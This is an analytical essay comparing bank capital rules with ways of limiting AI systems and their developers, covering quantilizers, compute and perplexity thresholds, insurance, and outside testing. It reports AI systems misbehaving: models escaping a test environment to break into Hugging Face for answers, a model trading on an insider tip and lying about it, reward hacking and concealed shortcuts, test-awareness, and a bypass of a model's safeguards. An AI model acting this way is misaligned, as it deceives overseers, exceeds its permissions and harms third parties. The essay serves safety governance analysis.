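Developers limit AI systems largely through proxies, such as automated tests and programs that score answers. Some limits are more direct, such as denying a system access to a bank's payment system. Without that access it can't make a payment, whatever its test scores, though the restriction may have a flaw. In July 2026, two OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the test's answers. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Jon Danielsson (2026) calls this the first known case of AI running a real attack on its own.

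Rules for AI companies use proxies too. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains. Only training counts, so a company can stay under the threshold while making a model more capable by letting it work longer on each answer. California and New York laws refer more directly to harm, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. But nobody can observe that harm in advance, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes limits based on expected harm, still uses benchmark scores to estimate what a model can do.

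The premise about gain applies less directly to AI systems. A bank makes more money when it lowers its capital requirement. An AI system has no income, but training reinforces any shortcut it tries that scores better than honest work. After training, the system will look for shortcuts only if it has acquired the habit. METR's tests suggest that some finished models have, though the strength of the habit can vary between models.

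AI companies have the most to gain from complying as cheaply as possible when a rule concerns rare disasters. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, so a company that fixes the problem gains sales. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such reward. Trout cites reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous abilities, or running them only after releasing the model. Anthropic has warned investors that more safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

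The premise about search clearly holds for AI systems, which try many answers in training and can run as many copies at the same time. A company can also easily repeat a safety test with different settings, though it can't train a hundred frontier models and release the one that looks safest. If a model has a 10% chance of passing a noisy test, 20 independent attempts give an 88% chance of at least one pass. A company that reported only the best result would make its model look safe without changing it.

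Developers often learn about gaps much sooner than bank regulators do. Anthropic caught one problem early enough to lose only three days of training, while American regulators took six years to abolish the conduit exemption. Developers may still be slow to find gaps that a system exploits without mentioning them. Governments are in a worse position because they see mainly what companies report to them.

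### AI inside the banks

In finance this is no longer just an analogy, because banks can use AI to search the capital rules. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada treat AI as a "rational maximising agent", which is also how economists usually treat banks. Neither a supervisor writing rules for a bank nor a bank instructing its AI can cover every situation. The supervisor must therefore control the bank while the bank controls its AI, and either can fail to do so.

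The rules for individual banks make a good target because they are public and change slowly. Danielsson suggests in his slides that AI could find "leverage that does not show up as leverage", or get a portfolio through a stress test without making it safer. Danielsson expects the most damaging examples to be legal and calls them "adversarial compliance".

The evidence for this comes mostly from experiments. Danielsson and Uthemann cite one in which researchers told a language model that insider trading was unacceptable and then gave it an illegal tip. The model traded on the tip and lied about it. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes simulations by Dou and colleagues in which trading algorithms learned to collude without being told to and without communicating.

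In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) conclude from a theoretical model that AI makes crises faster and more severe. *The Political Economy of AI-Driven Financial Supervision* also predicts that technologically advanced firms will use AI to game the rules, but argues that AI is unlikely to increase systemic risk.

### Motives, copies and speed

Regulators have to take a bank's desire for profit as given, but an AI system's aims come partly from its training. A developer could in principle build a system that doesn't look for gaps in its limits. But training can also create the tendency to look for them, as it did when Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed tasks. Being able to shape a system's aims helps a developer only if it can tell which aims the training has produced, and the available methods for checking are unreliable.

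Penalties are less useful against an AI system than against a bank. Danielsson and Uthemann argue in an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that lost bonuses and damaged reputations mean nothing to an algorithm. Blum's case for the leverage ratio depends on a bank having something to lose if it is caught lying. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a lower score in training. Lower scores do change behavior, but in Google's accidental experiment they mostly taught the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

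Developers have a large advantage over bank supervisors because they can copy a system and rerun it, which is impossible with a bank. A supervisor may need ten years of data to show that a bank's reported default probabilities are slightly too low. A developer can test for a similarly small difference in how often a system cheats by running it on 10,000 tasks, perhaps overnight. The developer can also repeat a task with and without a temptation to cheat, and look inside the system while it works.

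This advantage shrinks if the system can tell that it is being tested. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, write that such awareness has no analogue in banking. This is a surprising claim from Federal Reserve economists, since banks do much the same thing when they shrink their balance sheets for the reporting date. The AI version is probably harder to deal with. Regulators can keep a reporting date secret or average over the whole quarter, but a system may recognize a test from its content.

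Rule writers are at a disadvantage when a system can find gaps in the rules quickly. Danielsson and Uthemann use the example of EURISKO, a 1980s program that designed fleets for a battle game. It beat its human opponents partly by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest could maneuver. The organizers changed the rules after each victory, but the program found new gaps, and they eventually told its creator not to come back.

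Rule-makers can use AI as well. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest translating a rulebook into a form that a program can search for undesirable behavior the rules would allow. They still expect those looking for gaps to have the advantage, because finding one gap is enough, while the authorities have to watch the whole system. That seems right for rules already in force. Before a rule takes effect, rule-makers can at least take their time, though they can't test it against AI systems that don't exist yet.

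### Bargaining and bailouts

Banks also bargain over their rules and have won delays, exemptions and lower risk weights. Danielsson and Uthemann note that rules meant to protect the whole financial system are especially open to lobbying, and that it is hard to argue for spending money now to prevent a distant crisis. AI companies can lobby in the same way, and rules to prevent rare AI disasters have the same weakness.

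An AI system doesn't negotiate over its training score, which gives its developer an advantage over a bank regulator. That could change as AI systems produce more of the information people use to judge them. Danielsson describes banks' AI systems writing reports for supervisors while optimizing against the requirements those reports cover.

The most important difference is what happens after a failure. Governments can rescue a bank or its depositors, but taxpayers then bear the loss, and the output lost in a recession never comes back. Still, the country recovers and regulators write new rules. According to a database that Danielsson and Uthemann cite, a typical rich country has a systemic financial crisis about one year in 43. Regulators have learned much of what they know about capital rules from these many failures.

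Later payments or rule changes might not be able to repair some AI failures. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, no payment would bring back the dead, and if people lost control of a very capable system, they might be unable to revise the rules at all. Harms on that scale are a reason to set stricter limits than banks face, and to accept more lost benefits in exchange. For a deleted file or a mistaken refund, revising the rules after each failure is reasonable.

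### What could take the place of capital

Capital absorbs a bank's loss whether the error was in a risk weight, an internal model or a supervisor's judgment. Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing can do the same for AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions.

They give three reasons. Bank losses are all in money, while an agent might leak records, send a mistaken payment and break a law, and there is no agreed exchange rate between these. A dollar of capital covers a loss from any source, but safeguards are specific: staff who review an agent's actions can't also restore a deleted database. Finally, some harm is irreversible. To analyze this, they adapt the formula that banks use for expected credit losses:

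expected harm = chance of a harmful action × severity × reach

severity = size of the harm × (1 − chance of timely detection × chance of repair once detected)

Reach is how many accounts, records or systems the action can affect. With invented numbers, the second line works like this:

| | Payment sent by mistake | Customer records leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of timely detection | 90% | 90% |
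| Chance of repair once detected | 80% | 0% |
| Share of the harm that remains | 28% | 100% |

Perfect detection would reduce the 28% to 20% but leave the 100% unchanged. The factors also tend to worsen together, because an attacker who takes over an agent can make it do harm, hide the evidence and widen its access. In a simulation with made-up parameters, Nagaraj and Lee found an expected loss 2.1 times the product of the factors' averages.

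The paper also proves that detection and repair can never substitute for preventing an irreversible action. The proof assumes that human review can't stop the action beforehand, so the result is less general than it sounds. For example, a person who must approve each large payment before it is sent can stop one that nobody could recover.

Courts often assign rough monetary values to injuries and deaths, which also weakens the objection about a common unit. Money can therefore serve part of the function of capital for harms that people survive and can be compensated for.

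Liability is the simplest way to make a company provide that money. Its advantage over a capital requirement is that the bill depends on actual harm, so a company can't reduce it by scoring better on a risk measure. But the company can deny that its system caused the harm, and its shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth.

Suppose a company worth $60 billion can gain $2 billion by taking a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the expected loss to shareholders is only $0.6 billion, so they gain from the gamble. If the company had to buy $20 billion of insurance at a fair price, its expected cost would rise to $0.8 billion, still less than the $2 billion gain.

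That $20 billion is Trout's estimate of the most commercial insurers could cover for one company. In 2025, Trout judged that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily pay that much themselves, while many AI startups would go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might raise the money if their investors stayed calm. Anthropic has since applied to sell shares to the public, filing its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26.

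Actual insurance is far smaller. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reported that OpenAI had perhaps $300 million of cover, though the figure was disputed, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering settling lawsuits with investors' money. EconoFact explains that insurers have little data on AI incidents and fear that the costs could be enormous. Many were preparing to exclude some or all uses of AI from their policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Anthropic warns in its filing that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that the filing also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". No insurer could pay for the existential risks.

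Insurance spreads losses well only when they don't all happen at once. Suppose 100 companies each have a 1% chance a year of a $1 billion accident. If the accidents are independent, a shared fund of $4 billion will be too small in only about one year in 300. Failures are much harder to insure when all 100 companies use copies of the same AI model, although copying makes the model easier to test. If a single flaw causes an accident at every company, the fund needs $100 billion.

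Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, is more interested in what insurers could do before an accident. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, American plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another. The operators also own a mutual insurer, which requires them to belong to the institute and uses its inspections to set premiums. Trout proposes a similar insurer for the few largest AI developers, with compulsory cover for catastrophes only. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) supports the idea and would add strict liability, under which a company pays for harm it causes even if it was careful, and catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens.

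Such an insurer would still have to estimate risk to set premiums, so developers would have a reason to look safer than they are. Unlike a bank supervisor, it would lose its own money if they fooled it. But with so few members it would spread little risk, so most of its value would have to come from the inspections.

A proposal on an online forum follows the Basel rules more closely. Its author, a former trader at an investment bank, would make AI laboratories hold reserves that depend on how well outsiders can check their models:

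| Type of model | Reserve as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Specialized, with over 80% of outputs formally verified | 1–3% |
| General, has passed outside testing | 5–10% |
| Highly capable, with reasoning that can't be verified | 20–35% or more |

The proposal's main attraction is that a company would pay for measured risk before any accident. Investors would notice the cost, and managers might delay a risky release. But the categories would encourage the kind of arbitrage that banks practiced. A company with $10 billion of revenue from the riskiest type of model could free at least $1 billion by getting its model classified as the middle type. The verification threshold would be even easier to exploit. If 40 of a specialized model's 100 outputs are verified, adding 300 trivial, easily verified ones raises the share to 85%, but the original 60 remain unverified. The proposal acknowledges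 the danger of gaming and calls for independent researchers to produce the measures.

Revenue is also a poor guide to possible harm. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were taking an internal test, so the damage they could cause didn't depend on any revenue they earned. Even at the highest rate in the table, the $10 billion company would hold $3.5 billion, far less than a catastrophe might cost, so the reserve would work more as a tax on measured risk than as a buffer against losses.

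Bank capital discourages risk partly because shareholders care about losing it. Trout doubts that a larger reserve would help much with AI companies, and asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. This is only an intuition, but it is plausible for people who think they are racing to build the most important technology in history.

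Capital's most useful property is that it still works after the measure of risk has failed, and some technical safeguards share this property. If a company keeps a backup where its AI system can't reach it, it can restore a deleted database regardless of how the system passed its safety tests. But the backup covers only that kind of loss, and wouldn't help if the system had sent the data to someone else.

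## Limits and floors that ignore assessed risk, applied to AI

A leverage ratio limits a bank's size relative to its capital, no matter how safe its assets seem. An equivalent cap for AI applies no matter how safe anyone judges a particular action or model to be. A developer can cap what a system may do or how hard it searches for a high score, and governments can impose caps on developers.

### Caps on actions

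The developer of a customer-service agent that issues refunds could rely solely on the agent to recognize genuine claims, or could also limit its refunds to $2,000 a day. The limit works because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. If someone persuades the agent in one day that 500 false claims of $100 each are genuine, the company loses $50,000 without the limit and $2,000 with it.

The limit has to cover the right total, though. A limit of $100 per refund would do nothing here, because no single claim exceeds it. If the company runs 50 copies of the agent, each with its own daily limit, it can still lose $100,000 a day. And if the limit counts only refunds, it leaves out money the agent can give away as discounts, much as the early American capital ratios left out letters of credit.

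Permissions are simpler, since an agent without access to a database can't delete it. Caps on irreversible steps are harder to write because somebody has to decide which steps count. A company can make deletion reversible by keeping a copy for 30 days, but nobody can unsend an email. An agent that needed approval for every email would be nearly useless, and if the developer exempts emails that look harmless, the cap depends on a risk assessment again.

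Like the leverage ratio, caps on actions don't distinguish safe choices from risky ones, which is their main weakness. The agent's $2,000 cap treats a payment to a longstanding customer the same as one to an unknown account, so the developer still needs the agent to judge claims well.

### Quantilizers

A developer can also limit how strongly a system optimizes. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a method for this called quantilization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. The method starts from a distribution of actions that the developer trusts, such as the things a careful employee might do. The system ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to their original probabilities.

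If the system keeps the top 10%, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as before. No expected cost can therefore rise more than tenfold:

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution

The derivation assumes nothing about the cost except that it can't be negative, so the bound holds for every such cost, including ones nobody has thought of.

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the plans a careful employee might choose leads to a disaster costing $1 million. The expected cost is then $100 per decision. The score ignores these disasters, and in the worst case the disastrous plans all score near the top:

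| Plans kept | Average score | Highest possible chance of disaster | Highest possible expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (the employee's own choice) | 0 | 0.01% | $100 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.1% | $1,000 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1% | $10,000 |
| Top 0.01% | 3.96 | 100% | $1,000,000 |

The scores are in standard deviations above the employee's average and assume a bell curve. Keeping the top 10% raises the score by 1.75 and the possible harm tenfold. The next tenfold increase in possible harm adds only about 0.9 to the score. In the last row, the bound allows disaster to be certain, so it gives no protection.

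### When the bound is useless

The bound also does not ensure safety when the trusted distribution is already too dangerous. If a careful employee has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, keeping only the top 1% of the employee's possible actions could raise that chance to one in 10,000.

According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One problem is that the factor of 1/q compounds. Suppose a disaster requires three steps in a row, each with a 1% chance under the trusted distribution, so that its overall chance is one in a million. A system that keeps the top 10% of actions at every step can raise each chance to 10%, and the chance of disaster to one in 1,000. If the system instead applied the 10% cutoff once, to complete plans, the chance of disaster would rise at most tenfold, to one in 100,000.

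The bound also holds only if the score never underrates actions. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) analyzes cases where the score can underrate actions as well as overrate them. For example, half of an employee's actions might bring a hidden gain of $1,000 and the other half a hidden loss of $1,000. The employee's average hidden cost is then zero, so the bound for a quantilizer that keeps the top half, which is twice that average, is also zero. But the quantilizer might keep exactly the losing actions and lose $1,000 every time. If hidden gains have no upper limit, quantilization provides no guarantee.

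Carey tested the method on three simple video games with deliberately flawed scores. In one game, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the robot lean until it fell over. Quantilizers, which learned from recordings of people playing, did better than ordinary reinforcement learning in all three games.

According to Carey's abstract, quantilization outperformed the baselines. But it did somewhat worse than simply imitating the people, a more demanding comparison, in two of the three games, including the only one in which the theoretical guarantee applied. In the hopping game, a quantilizer that kept the top 1% did substantially better than imitation.

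### Staying close to a reference policy

A quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become. In *Correlated Proxies*, Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan limit the total departure from a reference policy instead. They prove how much true improvement a gain in the proxy then guarantees:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and both gains are in standard deviations under that policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures the departure. For a single choice by a quantilizer, it equals 1/q − 1. If scores follow a bell curve, the formula shows how good a proxy has to be before selection is sure to help:

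| Actions kept | χ² | Proxy gain | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Top 10% | 9 | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| Top 1% | 99 | 2.67 | 0.96 |

A worse proxy may still help, but the formula doesn't promise it.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested what the limit should apply to. In one simulation, a system gives insulin to diabetes patients, and its proxy puts too much weight on saving money:

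| Training method | True score, in thousands (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| None (the reference policy) | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no limit | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with a KL limit on each action | −73.4 |
| Proxy, with a χ² limit on the situations and actions that occur | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

If a system gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every dose, each action stays close to that policy, but the patients' glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Limiting the states that the actions lead to prevents this. For the same reason, a limit on total daily refunds works better than a limit on each refund.

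The insulin system achieved about 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought. In a simulation of pandemic policy, the best limited system achieved only about a fifth of it. These figures somewhat overstate what a developer could achieve, because the researchers picked the best strength for each limit using the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have.

### Can an imitation be trusted?

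All these guarantees are relative to the reference, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from. For language models, developers normally use as the reference a model trained to predict what people write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why such a model may be much less safe than the people it imitates.

An imitator can't predict with certainty what a person would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it assigns some probability to actions that no person would take. Suppose no employee would wire the company's savings abroad, but the imitator assigns this a probability of one in 1,000. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1% could do it 10% of the time without breaking its bound, because the bound is relative to the imitator's probabilities, not the employees'.

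Cohen and colleagues prove a related result about the KL penalty, for an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of the behavior it has seen and gives more weight to simple ones. One simple explanation is that people behave normally until some event that has never happened before, and then do whatever earns the most reward. This fits all past behavior, so the imitator has to give it some weight. A system under the penalty can therefore wait for such an event and then pursue nearly the maximum reward, while its measured departure from the imitator stays small. More training data hardly helps, because there is always some simple event that hasn't happened yet.

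The researchers acknowledge that present systems are too weak to show this exact failure. When they trained a language model under a KL penalty, the result was bad but not catastrophic. As a solution, they propose an imitator that asks for help when unsure, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

### What weaker optimization costs

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that limiting the amount of optimization is worthwhile, because it makes a system worse at planning in general, not just at finding loopholes. It is more favorable to training that ignores outcomes beyond a short horizon, which gives a system less reason to develop elaborate schemes.

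That objection is strongest when the score is accurate. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies systems that generate several answers and use the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grows, true quality typically rises and then falls. If the developer can find the peak, a system that stops near it is safer and gives better answers than one that generates more.

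Favoring high-scoring actions without always picking the top one helps a little. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robots that picked from 75 candidate actions. Without any selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Picking at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be chosen, raised that by about eight or nine points at the better settings. Choosing almost evenly among the candidates lost most of the gain. No single setting worked best in every case, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

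### Compute thresholds

For AI developers, the closest equivalent to a leverage ratio is a threshold on training computation. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that such a threshold is appealing because large training runs need scarce chips and energy that regulators can track, and because researchers could roughly predict a model's abilities from the size of its run.

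A common rule of thumb estimates the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model as six times the number of its parameters (adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it is trained on. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A company can make this calculation without judging whether the model is dangerous. A company that crosses the threshold may train as large a model as it likes, as long as it notifies the European Commission and assesses and reduces the model's most serious risks. It can also argue that its model is less capable than models above the threshold are presumed to be, and the Commission can extend the duties to models below the threshold.

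Newer methods have weakened the link between computation and ability. Developers train a language model in two main stages, first pretraining it to predict text and then applying reinforcement learning. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, companies made little progress for a time in scaling up pretraining and turned to reinforcement learning for large gains in mathematics and programming. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and its GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o.

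California's SB 53 expressly includes reinforcement learning in its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But the same total can still produce models of very different ability, and neither this threshold nor the EU's counts the computation a model uses when answering. Any fixed threshold also weakens as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that once took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train could be matched three years later with 5 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's threshold.

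### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should base shared safety standards on a model's perplexity after pretraining instead of the amount of computation used. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI measures the loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was as uncertain as someone guessing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the later models were as uncertain as someone guessing among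 2.1.

Companies would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Perplexity has an advantage over computation because it reflects more efficient training as well as larger runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one measure among several but points out that it covers only pretraining and is hard to compare between companies.

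Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarizes them. One is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models using Anthropic's internal index of overall ability:

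| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | nearly the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | roughly the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

Kaplan also objects that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. One way might be to switch to longer tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a 100-token passage is 90, so the average loss per token is 0.90. If longer tokens reduce the count to 90, the same total gives an average of 1.00. Measuring loss per character would prevent this, but a company could still change the training data or choose harder test code. Each company currently measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can't easily compare the figures.

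The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic also worries that companies could use a pause in pretraining to find better ways to train, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

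A company at its perplexity limit could add reinforcement learning without lowering its model's loss. This closely resembles the objection that a leverage ratio leads banks to hold riskier assets. For European banks, Acosta Smith and colleagues estimated that the benefit of more capital was about ten times the harm from the extra risk. There is no such estimate for AI, but Kaplan's figures suggest that a shift to reinforcement learning could matter much more than the banks' shift to riskier assets. Reinforcement learning raised o3's score 22 points above GPT-4o's, while GPT-4.5, which had better pretraining, scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. Mowshowitz similarly concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining.

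Pretraining has since improved quickly again, so a limit on loss would still constrain companies. Bank regulators kept risk weights alongside the leverage ratio, and Kaplan similarly suggests that companies also track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are harder to measure than loss, and a company could game them too, but a trick that raises the loss wouldn't necessarily lower the other scores. The arguments on both sides of this debate come from companies that the limits would bind, which is a reason to check them carefully, though Kaplan's main argument rests on published scores and doesn't require trust in Anthropic's motives.

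### Minimum safeguards

A cap limits how far a developer can go, while a floor sets the least it must do. An AI version of Basel III's output floor would be:

required safeguards = the stricter of what the developer's tests call for and a fixed minimum

Developers' own tests currently determine most safeguards. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI tests whether a model has reached "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. If it has, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before releasing it. An internal group reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Under certain conditions, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

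A test that misses a dangerous ability therefore spares the company the cost of these safeguards, much as a low probability of default lets a bank hold less capital. A single result may matter more to the AI company, because a model just below "High" avoids a whole set of safeguards. Testers can also miss an ability by accident, for instance because they didn't know how to bring it out.

Anthropic came closer to a floor in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before determining whether the model needed them. It did so because it could no longer clearly rule out that need through testing. This is a better default than assuming a model is safe until a test shows otherwise, but Anthropic adopted it voluntarily.

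California's SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of protection. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but they choose the thresholds and safeguards themselves. The state can fine a company for violating its framework, but not for writing a weak one. The legislature's original version of New York's RAISE Act banned releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act largely follows California's approach. Both laws require companies to report serious incidents regardless of their test results, so they set a floor for disclosure but not for safeguards.

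The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, goes somewhat further. Signatories must examine four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. They still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. The nearest thing to a floor is the rule on theft, which requires their security to address at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a government. The AI Act also requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models, but "adequate" is open to wide interpretation.

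The value of a broader floor depends on how often developers' tests are wrong. Suppose basic safeguards cost $20 million per model, and a dangerous model released without them causes $2 billion of harm on average. If tests wrongly clear one model in 50, protecting all 50 costs $1 billion, which is worth paying if the safeguards prevent more than half of the harm. If tests wrongly clear only one in 500, protecting all 500 costs $10 billion, which is more than the harm the safeguards could be expected to prevent. Nobody knows the error rate, so minimums are easiest to justify for safeguards that are cheap and useful against many kinds of failure, such as protecting a model from theft or keeping a record of an agent's actions.

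## Outside judgment and undisclosed tests, applied to AI

To use discretion well, a bank supervisor needs information about the bank, the authority to act on it, and the will to act. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had the authority and most of the information, but were too slow to act. In AI, information and authority are mostly in different hands:

| Outside judge | What it can refuse | Evidence it uses |
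|---|---|---|
| Government testing institutes in the US and UK | Nothing | Its own tests, if the developer gives it access |
| The White House's framework for early access to models | Nothing, on paper | A classified test of hacking ability |
| US Commerce Department, through export controls | Foreign nationals' access to a model | Its own view of national security, with no published standard |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Nothing | The developer's compliance with state law |
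| Illinois attorney general | Nothing in advance, but can seek fines | Violations of that law |

### Testers without a veto

The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the British one is the AI Security Institute. In the weeks before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Outside testers are valuable because they may try things a company's staff wouldn't think of, or find problems the staff would rather not find.

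Outside testers depend on the company's cooperation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promised government testers earlier access to the company's models and safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and a large amount of computing power. This should improve the tests, but it also gives the testers more to lose if they fall out with the company.

Publishing the results would give the testers some influence even if they had no veto. Ward, the former Bank of England supervisor, thought embarrassment was an underrated tool, and it works best when other people hear about the problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for publishing results, and they left out some frontier developers. In June 2026 a senator wrote to ask about reports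 that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings (U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026)).

### Voluntary access

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), signed on June 2, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model, and the government helps choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

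The Congressional Research Service points out that the framework will have gaps if big developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The definition is narrow in at least one respect, because it is based only on hacking ability and would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

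The government could not simply have made the review compulsory. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that a permit system would need a legal basis that the order does not invoke, and that courts would quickly stop a system that lacked one. But the government had another power that could keep a model off the market.

### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security organizations. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

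The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says the order contained no details and the government shared its evidence only verbally. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

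If that is right, the government asked whether anyone could get past the safeguards, when it should have asked how much an attacker would gain by doing so. Nobody knows how to make a model's safeguards perfect, so no developer can meet the first, stricter standard. Anthropic argued that applying it to every company would halt nearly all new releases.

This account comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome, and the government may have had evidence that it did not share. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The Cato Institute (2026), which generally opposes regulation, complained that there was no report of an expert-led evaluation behind the controls.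 Without such a report, outsiders can't tell whether the controls were a sound decision made for secret reasons or a mistake.

The controls ended on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards before and after this change and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If both were that strong, the change may have added little safety, though it did give the government a reason to lift the controls.

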